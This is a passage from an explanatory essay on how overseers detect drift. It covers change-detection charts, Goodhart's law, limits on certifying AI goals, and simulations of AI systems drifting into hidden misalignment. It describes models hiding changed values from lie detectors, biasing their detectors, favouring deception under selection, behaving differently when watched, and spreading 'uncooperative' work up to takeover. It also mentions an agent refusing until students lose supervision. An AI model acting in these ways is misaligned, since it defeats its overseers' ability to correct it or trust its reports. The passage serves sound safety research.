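Information here means how strongly an average reading supports "something has changed" over "nothing has changed". If readings follow a bell curve whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, the information equals d²/2. Halving the shift therefore cuts the information to a quarter and makes the shortest possible detection delay about four times as long.

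Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay when the shift is large. Raising h from 5 to 6 makes them 2.7 times rarer, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 10.4 readings to 12.4. But for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay grows from 139 readings to 249. Such a shift adds 0.25 per reading on average and the overseer subtracts 0.5, so the sum tends to fall back to zero even after the change, and only a chance run of high readings sets off the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) finds that in such cases the delay grows as a power of the false-alarm interval rather than as its logarithm. An overseer who cares about small shifts should therefore reduce k, as in the last column of the table.

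More precise readings also speed up detection. If the variation in the survey comes from sampling, asking four times as many viewers halves the standard deviation. A real change that equalled a quarter of a standard deviation now equals half of one, and the average delay falls from 139 weeks to 38 with no increase in false alarms. A larger sample does not reduce variation from causes that affect all viewers at once, such as the holidays that the staff blamed for the first dip.

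### Why gradual drift is harder to catch than a jump

All the figures in the table are for a change that starts at full size and stays there. Suppose instead that viewers' regret rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, reaching a full standard deviation after 50 weeks. For the first 25 weeks the shift is smaller than the usual allowance of 0.5, so the sum tends to fall back to zero.

Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that grow over time. The shortest possible detection delay is roughly the time the total information takes to reach the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. For this drift, the information in week t is (0.02t)²/2, which adds up to about 0.0004n³/6 over n weeks. It reaches ln 465, or about 6.1, in week 45. For an immediate jump of one standard deviation, the same formula gives 12 weeks, slightly more than the 10.4 in the table, so 45 is probably a little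 too high as well. But the estimate assumes a chart designed for this exact rate of drift, which a real overseer would not know. After 26 weeks, even a very attentive overseer would have only a fifth of the evidence needed. If the drift were half as fast, the delay would be 72 weeks.

Slow drift can also shift the baseline overseers use to detect it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) concludes that monitors with fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while monitors that keep updating their baselines can come to treat slow drift as normal.

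The assumptions behind the table are doubtful for AI systems. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, favours using such methods to monitor deployed language models, but points out that users adapt to earlier answers, companies update the models, and the sources that a model searches keep changing. Readings then depend on one another, and the baseline may shift. If one cause pushes up five readings in a row, a chart that treats them as independent will raise more false alarms than the table indicates.

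*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of such charts on conversations with language models. The researchers made some of the conversations drift on a set schedule. They chose alarm rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. Within 33 turns, CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one of these models and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations with each model. In another part of the study, the conversations meant to be stable deteriorated on their own, so the researchers had no sound baseline. The samples are small, but the results suggest that overseers should measure a chart's false alarms and delays on their own system before relying on published tables.

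### Correcting with old information

An alarm shows that something has changed, but overseers still have to decide how much to correct. The textbook chapter estimates the new average from the size of the sum and the number of readings since the sum was last zero. In its example the estimate is 55.2, so the operator turns the process down by 5.2. This leaves more than a point of the shift uncorrected, because the count includes six readings from before the jump. The operator can watch the result and adjust again.

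Repeated adjustment can go wrong if people steer by old figures. Let x be the gap between what a process does and what its overseers want. Suppose they correct it continually in proportion to the gap as it was a time T ago:

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x′(t) is how fast the gap changes and k is the strength of the correction, not the chart's allowance. The gap would shrink smoothly for any k if there were no delay, but a delay means people keep correcting for a gap that may already have closed.

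This becomes dangerous at the point where the gap can keep swinging without growing or shrinking, as in x(t) = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωT). Shifting a cosine by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a sine, so the two sides agree at every moment if ωT = π/2 and ω = k, which gives kT = π/2, or about 1.57. If kT is below about 0.37, the gap closes without overshooting. Between about 0.37 and 1.57, the gap overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last and it settles at zero. Above about 1.57, the swings grow.

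Suppose the video company wants long clips to make up half of its feed but finds they have drifted to 60%, a gap of 10 points. The engineers adjust the ranking every day, but their figures are four weeks old. They could remove a fifth of the reported gap each week (k = 0.2, kT = 0.8) or half of it (k = 0.5, kT = 2).

| Week | Gap with k = 0.2 | Gap with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
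| 8 | −2.8 | −10.0 |
| 12 | −2.1 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | −26.0 |
| 24 | 0.3 | −7.8 |
| 28 | −0.2 | 38.6 |

With the gentler correction, the engineers remove 2 points a week for the first four weeks, overshoot slightly and end up close to their target. With the stronger correction, they remove 5 points a week, for a total of 20 points before they see any effect in their figures. They then see that long clips are too rare and correct just as strongly in the other direction. By week 28, long clips fill almost 89% of the feed, compared with the 60% they would have filled if the engineers had done nothing.

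The strongest correction that still settles is 1.57/T, where T is the age of the figures. This is 39% of the gap a week for figures that are four weeks old, and 12% for figures that are thirteen weeks old. The longer the delay, the gentler a continuing correction has to be, even though managers who learn late that something is wrong are likely to want drastic action.

If the source of the drift is still active, gentler correction leaves a larger permanent gap. When the feed keeps drifting by d points a week, the equation becomes x′(t) = d − k x(t − T), and the gap settles at d/k instead of zero. With a drift of 1 point a week and k = 0.2, the gap would settle at 5 points. The engineers could reduce it by correcting harder, but with a four-week delay they can't get it below about 2.5 points without setting off growing swings. Halving the delay would halve that limit.

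The equation describes overseers who react to each report without accounting for the corrections they have already made. Engineers who track corrections that have not yet shown up in the figures, and subtract their expected effects from the reported gap, can safely act more forcefully if their predictions are accurate. A single rollback also avoids the problem, because nobody repeats it while waiting for results. Real delays vary and real systems respond less regularly than the equation assumes, so 1.57 is more useful as a warning about combining delay with forceful correction than as a basis for policy.

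### Why a proxy can help at first and then harm

So far we have assumed that the overseers know what to measure, but an optimisation process often has only a proxy. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this happens in systems that learn by trial and error to collect a reward.

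A behaviour can be described by how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction through this shape, and a behaviour earns more the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the purpose point in different directions, but if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the first steps towards the proxy also serve the purpose. Sooner or later training reaches a side of the shape and can only slide along it. Sliding still raises the proxy, but it may lead away from the purpose.

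A simplified video feed shows the effect. The ranking software can raise the quality of clips or how long they delay their answers, and each unit of either adds one point to minutes watched. For viewers, each unit of quality adds 2 points of value and each unit of delay subtracts 1. Quality can rise by at most 4 units, and delay by at most 10.

| Stage | Quality | Delay | Minutes-watched score | Value to viewers |
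|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra quality runs out | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Later | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Delay reaches its limit | 4 | 10 | 14 | −2 |

At first the software raises quality and delay equally, because both add equally to the score, and viewers gain on balance. Once quality can't rise any further, only more delay can raise the score. The gap between the proxy and the purpose then grows, even though neither has changed, because the software has used up the improvements that served both.

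Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can avoid such a fall if the overseers know an upper limit, θ, on the angle between proxy and purpose. They should stop at the first point where

proxy gained in the next stage ÷ distance moved < R × sin θ

where R is the most that the proxy can gain per unit of distance. In the example R is √2, or 1.41, and the angle is about 72 degrees, so the right side is 1.34. The first stage gains 8 points over a distance of 5.66, which is 1.41 per unit, and training continues. The next stage would gain only 1 per unit, so training stops at the best point for viewers. The rule gives the best guaranteed result along the training path as long as the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, which the paper expects to be approximately true of most training methods.

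The outcome depends on θ. If the engineers had wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees, the right side would have been 0.91 and they would have continued to a value of −2. Too much caution also loses value. Suppose instead that viewers enjoy suspense, so that a unit of delay is worth +1 to them. Engineers who still allowed for 72 degrees would stop at a value of 12 when they could have reached 18.

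Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross, with randomly generated purposes and proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Because the proxies were random, the 19.3% is not an estimate for products whose designers chose a proxy, whether with care or because it was easy to count. Researchers have measured similar rises and falls when training language models.

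### Whether anyone can find the turning point beforehand

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

Maier and colleagues build on proofs by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about picking only the options with the highest scores. Each score is the sum of an option's true value and an error. Stricter selection keeps helping if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, stricter selection eventually picks options for their errors, and in the worst case true value falls without limit. Developers would need to know how common extreme errors are to tell which case applies. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know this, because nobody can write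 human purposes down as a formula to compare the scores with.

Suppose the value of clips to viewers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A clip's score equals its value, except that one clip in a thousand uses a trick that adds 10 points to its score. If the site shows the top tenth of clips by score, their average value is 1.7. For the top hundredth, the average is 2.4. For the top thousandth, it is 0, because every clip uses the trick. Engineers who looked only at the first two averages would expect the third to be higher.

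However, people can judge a clip without a formula. One in ten clips in the top hundredth uses the trick, so a reviewer who watched fifty of those clips would almost certainly find examples of it. Maier and colleagues infer too quickly that, because nobody can write the purpose down, nobody can learn about the errors in advance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive expert judgements in a similar way to estimate the angle between proxy and purpose.

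Sampling has limits too. In the top tenth, only one clip in a hundred uses the trick, so a reviewer who watched fifty would miss it about 60% of the time. If only one clip in a million had an enormous error, no sample of practical size would reveal it until selection was strict enough to favour such clips. The reviewers may also have changed along with the feed, as Bob did. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that developers cannot get a guarantee in advance, though they can often get a warning. The stopping rule does not provide a guarantee either, because it depends on an unknown angle instead of an unknown turning point.

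Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since complex purposes leave a system many ways to go wrong. They concede that the underlying proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so their argument gives reason for concern but doesn't show how often the harmful case occurs. They propose limiting optimisation by stopping early to leave a safety margin, but nobody can measure that margin without knowing where optimisation becomes harmful.

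Developers could instead optimise in short stages, have people judge a random sample of results after each stage, and go back to the last good version if value has fallen. They would then find the turning point just after passing it. That is good enough for a video feed, where one bad stage does limited harm, but not for a system where a single stage could do irreversible damage or make the system resist correction. Maier and colleagues worry most about this second case, where a conservative limit makes sense even if nobody can say exactly where it should be.

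### Certifying that an agent will keep its goal

If someone could prove before launch that a system would never drift, overseers would not need to keep checking it. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen show two ways in which such a proof can be out of reach.

One obstacle is missing information. Suppose an AI agent has to update a company's service A, and reaches it through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. If the alias points to service B without the agent's knowledge, the agent updates the wrong service, but its log is identical to the log of a correct update. A monitor that reads only the log must produce the same result for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same log does not help. Correcting this requires information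 from outside the log, such as an authenticated identity for the service. Li and colleagues call the point where such information or judgement enters an *anchor*.

The other obstacle remains even if the certifier can read the agent's entire program. It rests on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a related limit on screening the plans of AI agents and gives a short version of Turing's proof. If an algorithm could always tell whether a program stops, someone could write a program that uses the algorithm to check itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

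Li and colleagues turn this into a result about goals. For any program P, one can build an agent that starts out pursuing the right goal and runs one instruction of P in the background at every step. If P ever stops, the agent switches permanently to a different goal, so it keeps its original goal forever if and only if P never stops. An algorithm that could correctly determine whether each agent of this kind keeps its goal could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

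For instance, P might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying the agent would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. A certifier for all agents would have to settle every question of this form.

Li and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can correctly decide whether an agent keeps its goals for every agent in a class that includes these constructions. They do not prove that any particular agent is impossible to certify. Rijo (2026) brought the result to a wider audience under the headline *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues*, which is broader than the theorem. Programmers can still prove that a loop which counts down from ten will end, despite Turing's result. Similarly, an engineer may be able to prove that an agent keeps its goal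 if the goal is stored in a file that no part of the agent can change.

A certifier can also avoid the limit by guaranteeing less. It can check a fixed number of steps by running them, return "don't know" in hard cases, or accept only agents designed to be easy to analyse. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and running time, which no real computer has, but checking every state of a large system would still take far too long. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that rewrite themselves, and adds that this does not imply such systems are unsafe.

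The theorem does not show that human judgement can fill the gap, either. Li and colleagues admit that an anchor able to do what the theorem rules out would need a power that no computer has, and that showing people have it would take a separate argument. Their case for keeping people in charge is instead that someone must have the authority to set and revise the goal. The theorem does support checking during operation. Overseers who watch the agent in the example can see the switch when it happens, even though nobody could have ruled it out for every such agent beforehand.

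### A checkpoint every thirteen steps

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart such checks can be. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least p, provided that all the steps before it were correct. The chance that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p to the power L. If the designer wants this to be no lower than a target τ, the longest stretch between checkpoints is

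L* = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the answer is 13, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49.

The figure of 13 steps depends heavily on the 50% target, which Li and colleagues chose only as an illustration. At that target, almost half of all stretches could contain an error by the time anyone checks. With a 90% target, the agent could take only two steps between checkpoints. If each step were 99% reliable, the 50% target would allow 68 steps.

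The rule also leaves out how reliable the checks are. For a task of 100 steps with a checkpoint at least every 13 steps, Li and colleagues assume that each check finds and repairs an existing error 99% of the time. Under that assumption, the risk that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If the checks worked only 90% of the time, the limit would rise to 33%. A company that follows the rule with tired or hurried reviewers may therefore get much less protection than the spacing suggests.

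By the same reasoning, a single check at the end of the task would leave an error at most 1% of the time. This does not make one late check better than eight earlier ones, because the 3.8% includes errors that a later check might still repair. But it does suggest that earlier checks are useful mainly for catching mistakes before they become hard or impossible to undo. Li and colleagues therefore want a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever that action falls in the count.

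Finally, designers have to decide what counts as a correct step. A reviewer who graded each of the research leader's agent's refusals separately could have rated the agent over 95% reliable while students lost their supervision. Each checkpoint therefore also has to cover the whole stretch of work.

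## Simulations of drift across successive AI systems

Checkpoints like these cover a single task, but AI systems also change between tasks. Developers train them on new data, give them longer memories and use them to help build their successors. After fifty such changes, a system may be far from what its developers intended, even if it passed the same tests after each one.

Nobody has yet followed an AI system through many rounds of updates with a reliable record of its aims at each one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take part in their own improvement, notes that models can behave differently when they think someone is overseeing them, but that such findings do not by themselves establish drift across updates. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations, in which they choose rules for how systems change and how overseers select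 among them, then run those rules for many rounds. The simulations show what follows from the rules, but not whether real AI systems obey them.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, explore what they call the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment in every round, as long as their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

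In one hypothetical example, a research agent's memory grows for months and gradually changes its values. At first the changes are obvious, and developers train them away. Later the agent hides its new values, so the developers use lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop responding. Agents that are caught return to alignment, though they may drift again, while those the detectors miss remain misaligned. Hidden misalignment can therefore build up over many rounds even if it is rare in each.

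Clymer and colleagues use an analogy from physics to explain why changes should lead away from alignment. A warm pot in a cold room loses its heat because molecules move randomly, and there are far more ways for heat to be spread out than concentrated in the pot. Alignment might likewise be a rare arrangement of a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that random changes usually disturb it. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Similarly, selection with one fixed measure may maintain alignment only for a time, because of Goodhart's law.

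Clymer and colleagues admit that the likeness between a limited supply of gas and a limited supply of selection is probably a coincidence. They also point out that developers can keep supplying new measures, just as the sun keeps warming the Earth. In practice, new measures need to arrive before misalignment gets past the old ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the analogy seems to apply equally well to misalignment. To survive selection, a system's misalignment has to stay hidden, and the system must do as well in training as an aligned one. That arrangement is also rare, so random changes ought to disturb it too. One reader of the post argued that damage to a language model's later training would probably make it behave like the plain text predictor it once was, perhaps incoherently but without new goals.

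The hypothesis therefore depends on drift going mostly one way. One reason it might is the *counting argument*, that many different goals are compatible with looking aligned but few amount to being aligned. Clymer and colleagues break this argument into three claims about the possible settings of a system's weights. First, among the settings that do well in training, far more must be covertly misaligned than aligned. Second, a path must connect the two groups without passing through settings that do badly. Third, after many training steps, a system must tend to end up in the larger group wherever it started.

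If all three claims were true and the covertly misaligned group were 99 times larger, a system that wandered for long enough would end up in it about 99 times out of 100. Without such a path, the difference in size would not matter, because training would push the system back whenever it began to leave the aligned group. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

### Two toy models of drift

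The first simulation starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. After each step, developers replace the misaligned agents they can detect with aligned ones. Each new agent's probability of misalignment and detectability are drawn from values present in the population at that point.

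The population drifts more and more slowly, because the agents that drift fastest tend to get caught first and slower ones replace them. After 20 steps, for example, most of the agents take more than 20 steps to drift. As a result, alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowers it by about the same amount. If the population lost 5 percentage points of alignment between steps 10 and 20, it would lose another 5 between steps 20 and 40, and its total loss since step 10 would reach 50 points only at step 10,240.

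The amount of alignment lost with each doubling depends on the starting population. When Clymer and colleagues changed the initial mix of drift probabilities, the slowdown came later, after more misalignment had occurred. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast, depending on how easily developers can find systems that rarely drift.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether drift happens, because its rules determine the answer in advance. Misaligned agents never become aligned again, and developers never remove one they cannot detect, so the number of hidden misaligned agents can only grow. Improving the detectors once, halfway through, would change the result.

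Most AI training adjusts one system gradually instead of replacing members of a population. The second simulation therefore follows a single model with only four adjustable numbers. They are its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures its alignment. Training raises

score = capability + detector reading − occasional small penalty on alignment

detector reading = (alignment + bias) × random noise, up to a maximum of 1

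The penalty represents batches of training data that happen to push the model the wrong way.

Suppose there is no noise and one such push lowers alignment from 1 to 0.9, so the reading also falls to 0.9. Alignment and bias affect the reading equally, so training restores it by raising each by 0.05. The reading is back at 1, but true alignment is only 0.95. After ten pushes and ten corrections, alignment has fallen to 0.5 while the reading is still 1.

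Noise alone can also make the detector overstate alignment. Because the reading can't go above 1, random errors can lower the reading of a perfectly aligned model but not raise it. An upward bias of 0.2 would keep most small errors from lowering the reading, so training favours it. Alignment can then fall to about 0.8 before the reading changes much.

In this version, training can distort the detector without penalty. Clymer and colleagues point out that a real detector may read the same internal representations that a model needs for other work, such as writing code, so distorting the detector would also make the model worse at that work. When they added a penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and with a high enough penalty the model stayed aligned. Developers would therefore benefit from looking for detectors that a system cannot mislead without becoming worse at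 its job.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. The experiments they cite had mixed results, and their own small experiment was inconclusive. They see no sign that existing models become covertly misaligned when nobody selects against misalignment. They think the hypothesis will probably prove wrong or unimportant in practice, but leave it open for more powerful systems. Those systems may go through more training steps, remember more and hide misalignment better, though developers will also have more AI labour to improve the detectors.

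### What happens when the tests change

The hypothesis is about fixed measures, but overseers can improve theirs. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of AI models, each with a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value to the world and a separate effect on an alignment test, and models that do better on the test leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it helps on the test but has negative value. In the simplest version, about 10% of beliefs are deceptive before selection begins, even with a correlation of 0.8 between test effect and true value.

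In another version, beliefs came from three clusters, and the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of them. Under a fixed test, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection probably caused only part of this difference, because the other clusters also contain some beliefs that pass the test and do harm.

Eicher then let the tests and the evaluators change. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when nothing else changed. Evaluators who became better at recognising true value reduced deception, but the models' test scores also fell, which could make a company reluctant to keep such evaluators. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation (random changes in beliefs between generations), true value rose, the deceptive share was almost 9 percentage points lower than with a fixed test, and test scores were about the same.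 Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. If deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's share, selection favours deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests that people could reduce this risk by allocating computing power according to objective performance on a well-defined task. That removes one opportunity for deception, but an objective measure, such as minutes watched, can still be a bad proxy.

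Selection can also favour alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that are built on the same technology and may all fail at once, after which people decide which ones to restore. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, selection can favour helping even though it is otherwise a disadvantage. Selection stops favouring it if people cannot tell which systems helped or if the systems learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment established through restrictions may erode once the restrictions end, so good test results under close control are weak evidence of how systems will behave later.

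### EleutherAI's model of AI labour

None of these simulations predicts when anything will happen. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a more ambitious model with inputs estimated from public data. Its main author, David Johnston, wanted to find out whether people could build an early warning system for loss of control over AI.

The model tracks the labour that goes into building new AI. People supply a fixed amount, and AI systems supply a growing amount. AI work is *uncooperative* if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that also misbehave. *Cooperative* work tends to produce cooperative successors. The labels apply to pieces of work rather than whole systems, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes both kinds.

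New uncooperative work has two sources. *Leakage* is what people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for example through an oversight in training. *Self-propagation* is what existing uncooperative work passes on. The overseers have already fixed some kinds of misbehaviour and can intercept them, which leaves

new uncooperative work = (1 − fixed share) × (leakage + r × u)

where u is the uncooperative share of all AI labour and r is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. The share then moves towards its fraction of everything new:

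u′ = 1.75 × (new uncooperative work ÷ all new work − u)

The factor of 1.75 reflects how quickly new AI systems replace old ones. The change u′ is measured against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time. Faster AI progress therefore follows the same path in less time, which leaves overseers less time to respond.

To calculate the fixed share, EleutherAI keeps track of three quantities, all relative to the amount of AI labour. Let b stand for problems that overseers have documented but not fixed, s for problems they have fixed, and e for whatever makes misbehaviour hard to see, including both deliberate evasion and the growing complexity of AI systems. Then

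observed share = (b + s) ÷ (b + s + e)

fixed share = s ÷ (b + s + e)

Problems move from b to s at the *repair rate*, ρ:

b′ = new monitoring − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

Each equation includes the last term because growing AI labour dilutes past work. When s is steady, it equals ρb, so the fixed share is ρ ÷ (1 + ρ) times the observed share. EleutherAI estimates ρ at 1.27, which makes the fixed share 56% of the observed share. If overseers observe half of all misbehaviour, they have fixed only 28% of the total.

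Only the share of problems that get fixed holds uncooperative work back. A company could document twice as many problems and gain little if its staff took twice as long to repair them. But staff can only repair problems that someone has found, so the share of problems observed limits what faster repairs can achieve.

### From 5% to 25%

At the start of the central run, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative, and people contribute five times as much labour as AI systems. Both people and cooperative AI systems leak 6.2% of their work, and r is 1, so uncooperative work reproduces itself as well as cooperative work does. The table shows the equations' results at the start and at a later time when human labour is negligible. The uncooperative share is 5% and the fixed share is 28% at both times, to isolate the effect of the decline in human labour.

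| Amount relative to AI labour | Start | Human labour negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Self-propagation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New uncooperative work, after fixes | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| All new work | 5.92 | 0.98 |
| Uncooperative fraction of new work | 5% | 8% |

At the start, most uncooperative work comes from leakage, and the uncooperative share is steady. As AI labour grows, leakage from people shrinks in proportion, but self-propagation does not. Uncooperative systems then make up 8% of new systems, and the share begins to rise. It rises only because AI systems do more of the work. People have not become more careless, and no AI system has become more deceptive.

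AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It passes 20% more than five years after AI labour matches human labour, and settles near 25%. According to the equations, overseers by then observe only about a third of misbehaviour, down from half, and would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 8%, compared with 2.5% at the start.

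EleutherAI classes a run as high-risk above 10%, but acknowledges that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The model is less reliable above that threshold because it leaves out what might happen if uncooperative systems actively fought the cooperative ones. It also assumes that overseers keep their safety effort constant, even while they watch the measured rate triple. The central run therefore projects what happens without temporal reflexivity, and real overseers might do better.

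EleutherAI calculated how large a single change would have to be to keep the uncooperative share of AI labour below 10%. Halving leakage from AI systems would be enough, as would about three times as much monitoring. Faster repairs alone would require a repair rate about six times higher, and even an extremely high rate would leave about 8% of AI labour uncooperative.

### Good and bad paths that look alike

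Because the inputs are uncertain, EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven of them drawn at random from wide ranges. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% over the long term. Among the runs that ended above 20%, half crossed 20% within about 1.4 years of AI labour matching human labour. The central run had reached only 10% by then. The fastest quarter crossed 20% within about five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

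Overseers would see only the observed rate of misbehaviour, which gives them some information about which kind of run they are in. The next table shows how often runs ended well when that rate had risen above its starting level and when it had not.

| When overseers look | Observed rate has not risen | Observed rate has risen |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

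Waiting for the second reading makes the judgement more reliable, but it takes about another year at EleutherAI's estimated growth rate. By then, the fastest quarter of the failing runs would have been above 20% for months, so overseers who wait may get the better evidence only after their correction window has closed.

For every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. A low observed rate can therefore never prove that development is on a safe path, however long overseers wait. Overseers can learn more from a high rate, because many bad paths have no good path that resembles them. By the time AI labour equals human labour, a third of all the sampled paths already differ from every good path by more than one percentage point.

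Sudden failures are easier to notice than gradual ones. EleutherAI simulated a sharp jump in leakage, modelled on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, and compared it with a smooth rise to the same end point. After the jump, observed misbehaviour rose and then fell, because the new uncooperative systems needed time to develop ways to avoid detection. The smooth rise produced no clear sign. However, to make the smooth rise match today's low observed rate, EleutherAI had to assume that overseers currently see only 7% of misbehaviour, well below the range it considers plausible.

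### Testing old models again

The observed rate of uncooperative work depends on both the true rate and the share that overseers catch. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that 5% of work is uncooperative and overseers catch half of it, or that 25% is uncooperative and they catch a tenth. EleutherAI suggests separating the true rate from the share caught with *retrospective audits*, in which overseers keep old AI models and test them again whenever better tests become available.

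Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks. The company stores the model, and newer tests later find rates of 3.8%, 4.6%, 4.9% and 5%. The stored model has not changed, so the increase must come from the testing. If the figures level off near 5%, that is probably close to the true rate, and the original test caught about half of the misbehaviour. Overseers could use such results to estimate how much their current tests miss.

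EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, recommends archiving models' weights, the test software and the conditions in which developers used the models. Those conditions are difficult to archive because AI agents often search the web, which is hard to preserve as it was. Audit results also arrive late, since they describe an old model when a newer one is already in use. EleutherAI suggests that companies could use older, better-understood models to develop AI, which would give the audits time to catch up.

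A levelling-off in the figures is reassuring only if the tests are still improving, because the figures would also level off if testers had run out of ideas. EleutherAI therefore wants evidence that the newest tests still find new kinds of misbehaviour in the newest systems.

EleutherAI's model predicts that newer tests will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, and EleutherAI reports support for this in the model cards that Anthropic publishes with its releases. The cards include scores from Petri, a set of alignment tests in which, according to Anthropic, one AI model simulates a range of situations and another scores the tested model's behaviour. EleutherAI found that individual models' scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise from one card to the next.

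This is weak support, because the tests also changed in other ways. Anthropic rewrote some of Petri's scenarios and added a check to make them more realistic, and each card used a different judging model. A stricter judge would raise an old model's score without finding anything the previous judge had missed. Testers could look for this effect by having the new judge score the old transcripts, then asking people to review a sample of the behaviour that only the new judge flagged.

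### Which inputs are guesses

The best-supported inputs come from company data. EleutherAI based the observed rate of 2.5% on figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and estimated the repair rate from how quickly known kinds of misbehaviour decline in newer models on the same Anthropic tests. The observed share of 50% is much less certain. EleutherAI considers anything from 30% to 90% plausible, partly by analogy with how often organisations detect intrusions into their networks.

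Nobody has measured leakage. EleutherAI estimated it by assuming that today's uncooperative share is steady, then assumed that AI systems leak as much as people do. It also assumed that a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to evasion as a unit of cooperative labour adds to monitoring, but said it had no strong reason to prefer a factor of 2 over a factor of 10.

The most important guess is how much misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems. EleutherAI models all of today's misbehaviour as doing so. It accepts that most of it does not, but expects this to change. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% and the central run would give no cause for alarm. But if uncooperative work reproduced itself just 4% better than cooperative work, the same equations would lead to a complete takeover. No existing measurement can distinguish between these cases.

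Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that AI companies' risk reports had not explicitly discussed misalignment spreading while particular models are in use, except for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. Self-propagation could also vary over time, so even a good average might not be enough. When EleutherAI let self-propagation and leakage fluctuate, the share of simulation runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and kind of fluctuation.

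EleutherAI concludes that spending on safety should roughly triple, but that figure depends on all of the model's guessed inputs. Its advice that companies and governments should prepare to change course quickly is better supported, because the observed rate rises in most of the bad runs, whatever the exact inputs. That advice assumes that people reading the figures will recognise a slow rise and act on it, which the model does not test.

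## Experiments on AI systems that drift

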